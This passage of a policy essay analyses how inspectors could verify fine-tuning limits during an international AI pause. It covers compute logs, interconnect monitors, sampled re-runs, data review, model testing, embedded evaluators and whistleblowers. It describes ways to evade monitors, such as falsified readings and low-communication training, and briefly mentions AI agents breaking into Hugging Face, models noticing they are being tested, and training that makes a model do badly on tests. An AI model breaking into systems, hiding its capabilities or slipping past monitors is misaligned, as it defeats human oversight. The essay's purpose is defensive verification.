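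| Run | H100-hours | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal fix (1.8 × 10^20 FLOP) | 50 | 3 hours | 3 minutes | 18 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Approval threshold (10^22) | 2,800 | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Fine-tuning limit (10^23) | 28,000 | 73 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| General limit (10^24) | 280,000 | 2 years | 12 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
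| Model B's pretraining (10^26) | 28 million | 200 years | 3.2 years | 117 days | 12 days |

A large company using 10,000 chips could reach the fine-tuning limit in an afternoon. The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected sites, but the host country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. By then the run would be over, and inspectors would have to look for traces of it.

Accounting errors are a bigger obstacle than speed. A company with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. If its logs are accurate to 1%, nearly 9 million chip-hours could be unexplained, enough for 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP or about 300 runs at the fine-tuning limit. To detect a single run, an auditor would need logs accurate to about 0.003%. Pretraining another Model B would take 3.2% of the company's annual chip-hours, so an auditor would detect it with the 1% logs. Logs accurate enough to enforce a ban on new frontier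 models can therefore be far too coarse to enforce a ceiling on fine-tuning.

A pause could avoid this problem by allowing fine-tuning only on a small, separate cluster. With 64 H100s, Model B's developer could add a language in about 11 hours, and the cluster could perform at most 2 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at the assumed speed. A 1% error would then hide only 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of the limit. Inspectors could watch 64 chips closely, but they would also need to know that the company's other 99,936 chips were only running models.

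### Telling training apart from serving customers

When many chips train a large model, each group of chips works on different text and then sends its proposed changes to the weights to the other groups, often every few seconds. This produces heavy traffic between groups. Groups that answer customers' questions exchange almost no data with each other. An inspector could therefore limit the connections between groups so tightly that the chips could still serve customers but could hardly train a large model.

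Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this for MIRI on two computers with two A100 chips each. They ran fine-tuning jobs as examples of forbidden training and measured the average traffic between the computers.

| Work | Traffic between the two computers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small models | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
| Training designed to communicate less | bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |
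| Generating images | up to 0.7 megabytes a second |
| Answering in text | about 0.01 megabytes a second |

One proposal is to limit data transfer to 1 megabyte a second. The low-communication method cut the total data sent from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still set off the alarm. The monitoring software took little work to build, and it shows how much data moves without revealing the content.

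The test used only four chips, and the proposed limit may be too strict for real services. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate about 1.4 megabytes a second for a group of 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1, which is over the limit. Loading a model onto the chips also breaks the limit, so inspectors would have to allow exceptions. The monitor runs on the developer's own machines, so the developer could falsify its readings. MIRI's researchers regard it as a starting point that needs secure hardware before it could convince a hostile party.

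For a limit on fine-tuning, the more serious gap is in the kinds of training covered. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that the large difference in traffic mainly holds for pretraining all of a model's weights. RL consists mostly of generating text, and LoRA changes only a small set of weights, so both need less communication. The limits also wouldn't stop training runs small enough to fit inside one group of chips. The paper leaves to future work whether RL could produce large capability gains within the limits. Until that is known, a pause can hardly rely on connection limits, since RL is the kind of fine-tuning it most needs to control.

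*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown, relies on related methods. It would convert data centres so that they could only run models, partly by removing the fast network between racks of chips. Critics of the plan assume each rack could still send 10 megabytes a second over the ordinary network. At that speed, sending one full update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours, making ordinary training impractically slow. For training methods that communicate less, the critics estimate only about a tenfold slowdown. They would like a thousandfold slowdown. In the AI Futures Project's optimistic case, 0.1% of the world's compute escapes monitoring, so slowing the monitored chips further would add little. The tenfold estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from a 72-billion-parameter model trained on only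 20 groups of chips. Frontier training would need thousands of groups, and nobody has published results at that scale.

Plan A would also wipe the chips' memory periodically, which would stop a hidden run from building on its earlier work. In one early trial, an attempted full wipe took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Supporters think arranging storage differently could cut the time to under an hour.

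Re-running samples of the work looks more promising for small ceilings. Inspectors would record what goes into and out of the chips, pick some of the declared jobs at random, and repeat them to see whether the same inputs give the same outputs. Suppose they divide a year's work into units of 10^18 FLOP, about 17 minutes on one H100. A hidden run of 10^23 FLOP would take up 100,000 units. If inspectors re-ran a random 0.003% of all units, their chance of picking at least one from the hidden run would be

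1 − (1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 95%

Sampling avoids the accounting problem because the chance of detection depends on the number of false units, however large the data centre is. But the records must cover all the work, and the software must give exactly the same answer each time. Developers have reported that repeatable software is only slightly slower, by about 5% in one case.

The developer would also have to let the inspectors' equipment run its model. Limiting data leaving that equipment to a very low rate would protect the weights because they are so large, but it would do much less to protect a training method that someone could describe in a paragraph. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its contents, might solve this. In an early experiment with tiny models, producing such a proof took over a million times longer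 than the original computation. That might be practical for a very small sample, but specialists disagree.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, would be enough for a rule within one country. It expects an international agreement to need hardware that can withstand a government's attempts to cheat.

### Reading the code and data

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could see all the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, but only under supervision. They would work at the training site or through a secure system approved by the technical body, which would log what they opened. They couldn't take away storage devices or copy the data. The technical body would also approve in advance a set of small changes that the developer could make during training.

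This gives inspectors enough access to check Model B's requests, but far too much text to read. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour. At that rate, the 50,000 refusal examples would take 2,500 hours, more than a working year. Two billion tokens in a new language would take 50 working years, and fifty languages would take 2,500 working years.

Random sampling reduces this work. If Model B's language data consist of 2 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 1,000 of those are worked solutions like the ones in s1, then one document in 2,000 is barred. An inspector who reads 6,000 documents at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That would take one reader 300 hours, or a team of eight about a week. With fifty times as much data, spread over fifty languages, and the same 1,000 solutions, the team would have to read 300,000 documents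 for the same chance, and it would need readers of all fifty languages. Inspectors would have to screen the data with software first and read what it flagged.

For RL, an auditor would do better to start with the code that scores the model's attempts than with the attempts themselves. Request 3 would produce 80 billion tokens of attempts, but the scoring code may be short enough to read in full.

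AI models could do much of the reading, and the AI Futures Project points out that their memories can be wiped afterwards to protect the company's secrets. So far they have been unreliable auditors. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated, two of them from METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. That incident was complicated, though, and deciding whether a document contains a programming exercise is much easier.

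The data may also include things that inspectors shouldn't see. Scher and colleagues list personal, health and banking information, trade secrets and classified material. Request 1 would raise this problem if it drew on customers' conversations. A developer could remove names before inspection, but the inspectors would then need a way to check that it had removed nothing else.

Trade secrets would probably cause the most trouble between governments, because American and Chinese inspectors would both read a developer's training code and the technical body would share everything it learned with both countries. Even with a ban on removing storage devices, inspectors could remember what they read. Companies that spent years developing a training method would therefore have a strong reason to oppose a data-and-task limit, or to keep their best methods out of any run that needed approval.

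The hardest part for inspectors would be classifying the data. Practice at maths can improve coding, so they would have to consider the skills a dataset might improve as well as its subject, and two inspectors could reasonably disagree about a set of logic puzzles. Before the pause, drafters could have both governments separately classify the same trial datasets. If they disagreed on one in five, the categories would need rewriting.

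Inspectors would also need evidence that the developer trained on the data it showed them. The developer could save a checkpoint after each hundredth of the run, and inspectors could repeat a few of these stretches with the declared code and data to see whether they got the same weights. Repeating five stretches would take 5% of the run's compute. It would give inspectors a 97% chance of catching at least one stretch that used other data if half of them had, but only a 5% chance if just one had.

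### Testing unreleased models

Under a capability rule, inspectors would need access to the models but would not need to read the data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint, shortly before release, couldn't have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also lists models' awareness of being tested as a limit on such tests. For Model B, testers would need the sealed base model, every checkpoint that the rule covered, versions with the refusals removed, and permission to do a little fine-tuning.

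Inspectors would also have to confirm that customers get the version the inspectors tested. They could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, a short number computed from the file that changes if any weight changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the files in use. Or they could re-run a few of the service's answers on their own copy of the approved model.

Repeated testing would take a lot of labor but little compute by a large company's standards. A full run of METR's suite comes to about 1,840 attempts. If each takes 500,000 tokens, testing Model B uses 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP, twice as much as the refusal fix being checked. Testing the base model too would double that. If a person spends ten minutes checking each attempt for cheating, reviewing both models' attempts takes over 600 hours, which rules out a full test of every weekly fix. The rules might instead call for quick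 tests on short questions after small fixes and tests on long tasks every three months. A gain that appeared only on long tasks could then go unnoticed for up to three months.

Scher and colleagues would have the technical body's officials run the tests, in its facilities or in monitored data centres. Other governments could learn which tests were run and perhaps see a summary, but they couldn't access the models without the owner's permission. In the draft, these tests only inform the FLOP limits. If a test result could make a model illegal, China would probably want to see the evidence against an American company's model, and the United States would probably want to see the evidence against a Chinese one. Each government could submit private questions for officials to run on the other's models. But a good test of biological weapons skills contains dangerous information, so only a very small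 group could see some of the questions.

Test results under a capability rule also can't show that the developer has submitted all its models. If the developer of Model B submitted one version for testing and kept another secret, every result could be accurate and the rule would still fail. Inspectors would need the chip records to find out whether there had been other runs.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

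In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Both companies have since begun doing this, on quite different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team's six members have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

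OpenAI named four groups a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour after post-training. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

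METR's assignment at OpenAI comes closest to an audit of fine-tuning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of a planned study in which METR could sample checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest RL run to date. An auditor of Request 3 would want much the same material. But METR will be looking for misbehaviour, and none of the assignments OpenAI has described involves checking how much compute a run used or whether it raised the model's capabilities.

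Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise. The main complaint is that the assessors have limited contact with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

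OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo Research learns something only from a conversation with an OpenAI employee, it may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats its right to explain these limits in public as essential. Treaty inspectors should have the same right, because if they reported what they couldn't check, the other government would know where to look.

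Money could also compromise the auditors. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other business with an AI company should do this work. In a pause, governments would presumably pay the inspectors. That would remove this conflict, but the inspectors would then answer to governments with interests of their own.

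There are also very few of these people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and anything they don't have time to read will go unreviewed. Verification would need many more. Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector at a data centre day and night would take about ten people, since each post needs four or five to cover all the shifts. These inspectors would watch the chips, and other specialists would have to read the datasets or run tests.

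The AI Futures Project describes several levels of access for auditors. At the lowest, they read public information. At the next, they can have a list of questions answered or benchmarks run. Higher levels let them use company systems as an employee would, then work inside the company, and finally measure its compute directly, for example by tapping the network. Auditors could start checking a capability rule at the benchmark level, though testers would need more access to remove refusals. Checking data takes at least an employee's access. Direct measurement suits a compute ceiling best, so a ceiling may need the most intrusive equipment even though it requires the least judgement from inspectors.

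### Whistleblowers

Employees can know about a hidden training run that no meter records. The AI Futures Project suggests that if penalties were harsh enough, employee interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to check how a company divides its compute. Interviews and whistleblower protection would help even more with a data-and-task limit, because an engineer who builds coding tasks knows what they are for even if company records mislabel them. Under a capability rule, whistleblowers would be needed mainly to report training that makes a model do badly on tests.

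The MIRI draft would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations in good faith, along with family members at risk because of the report. It forbids dismissal, blacklisting and prosecution, cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop a report, and sets up reporting channels that can be anonymous. Countries would also offer asylum. The draft goes further than the nuclear treaties here, since Scher and colleagues find nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that protects informants from their own government. They also considered paying whistleblowers, but worried that governments would see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

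A dispute at OpenAI shows why such protection matters even without a treaty. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October. A company spokesperson said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Whoever is right about the dismissals, staff who fear for their jobs will tell auditors less.

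Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers in total, few enough for inspectors to interview a large share. However, their draft allows a researcher's home government to oversee the interview, to guard against misconduct. An engineer is unlikely to describe a secret training run in front of an official from her own government, especially if that government ordered the run. The anonymous channels and the offer of asylum would probably produce more reports than the interviews.
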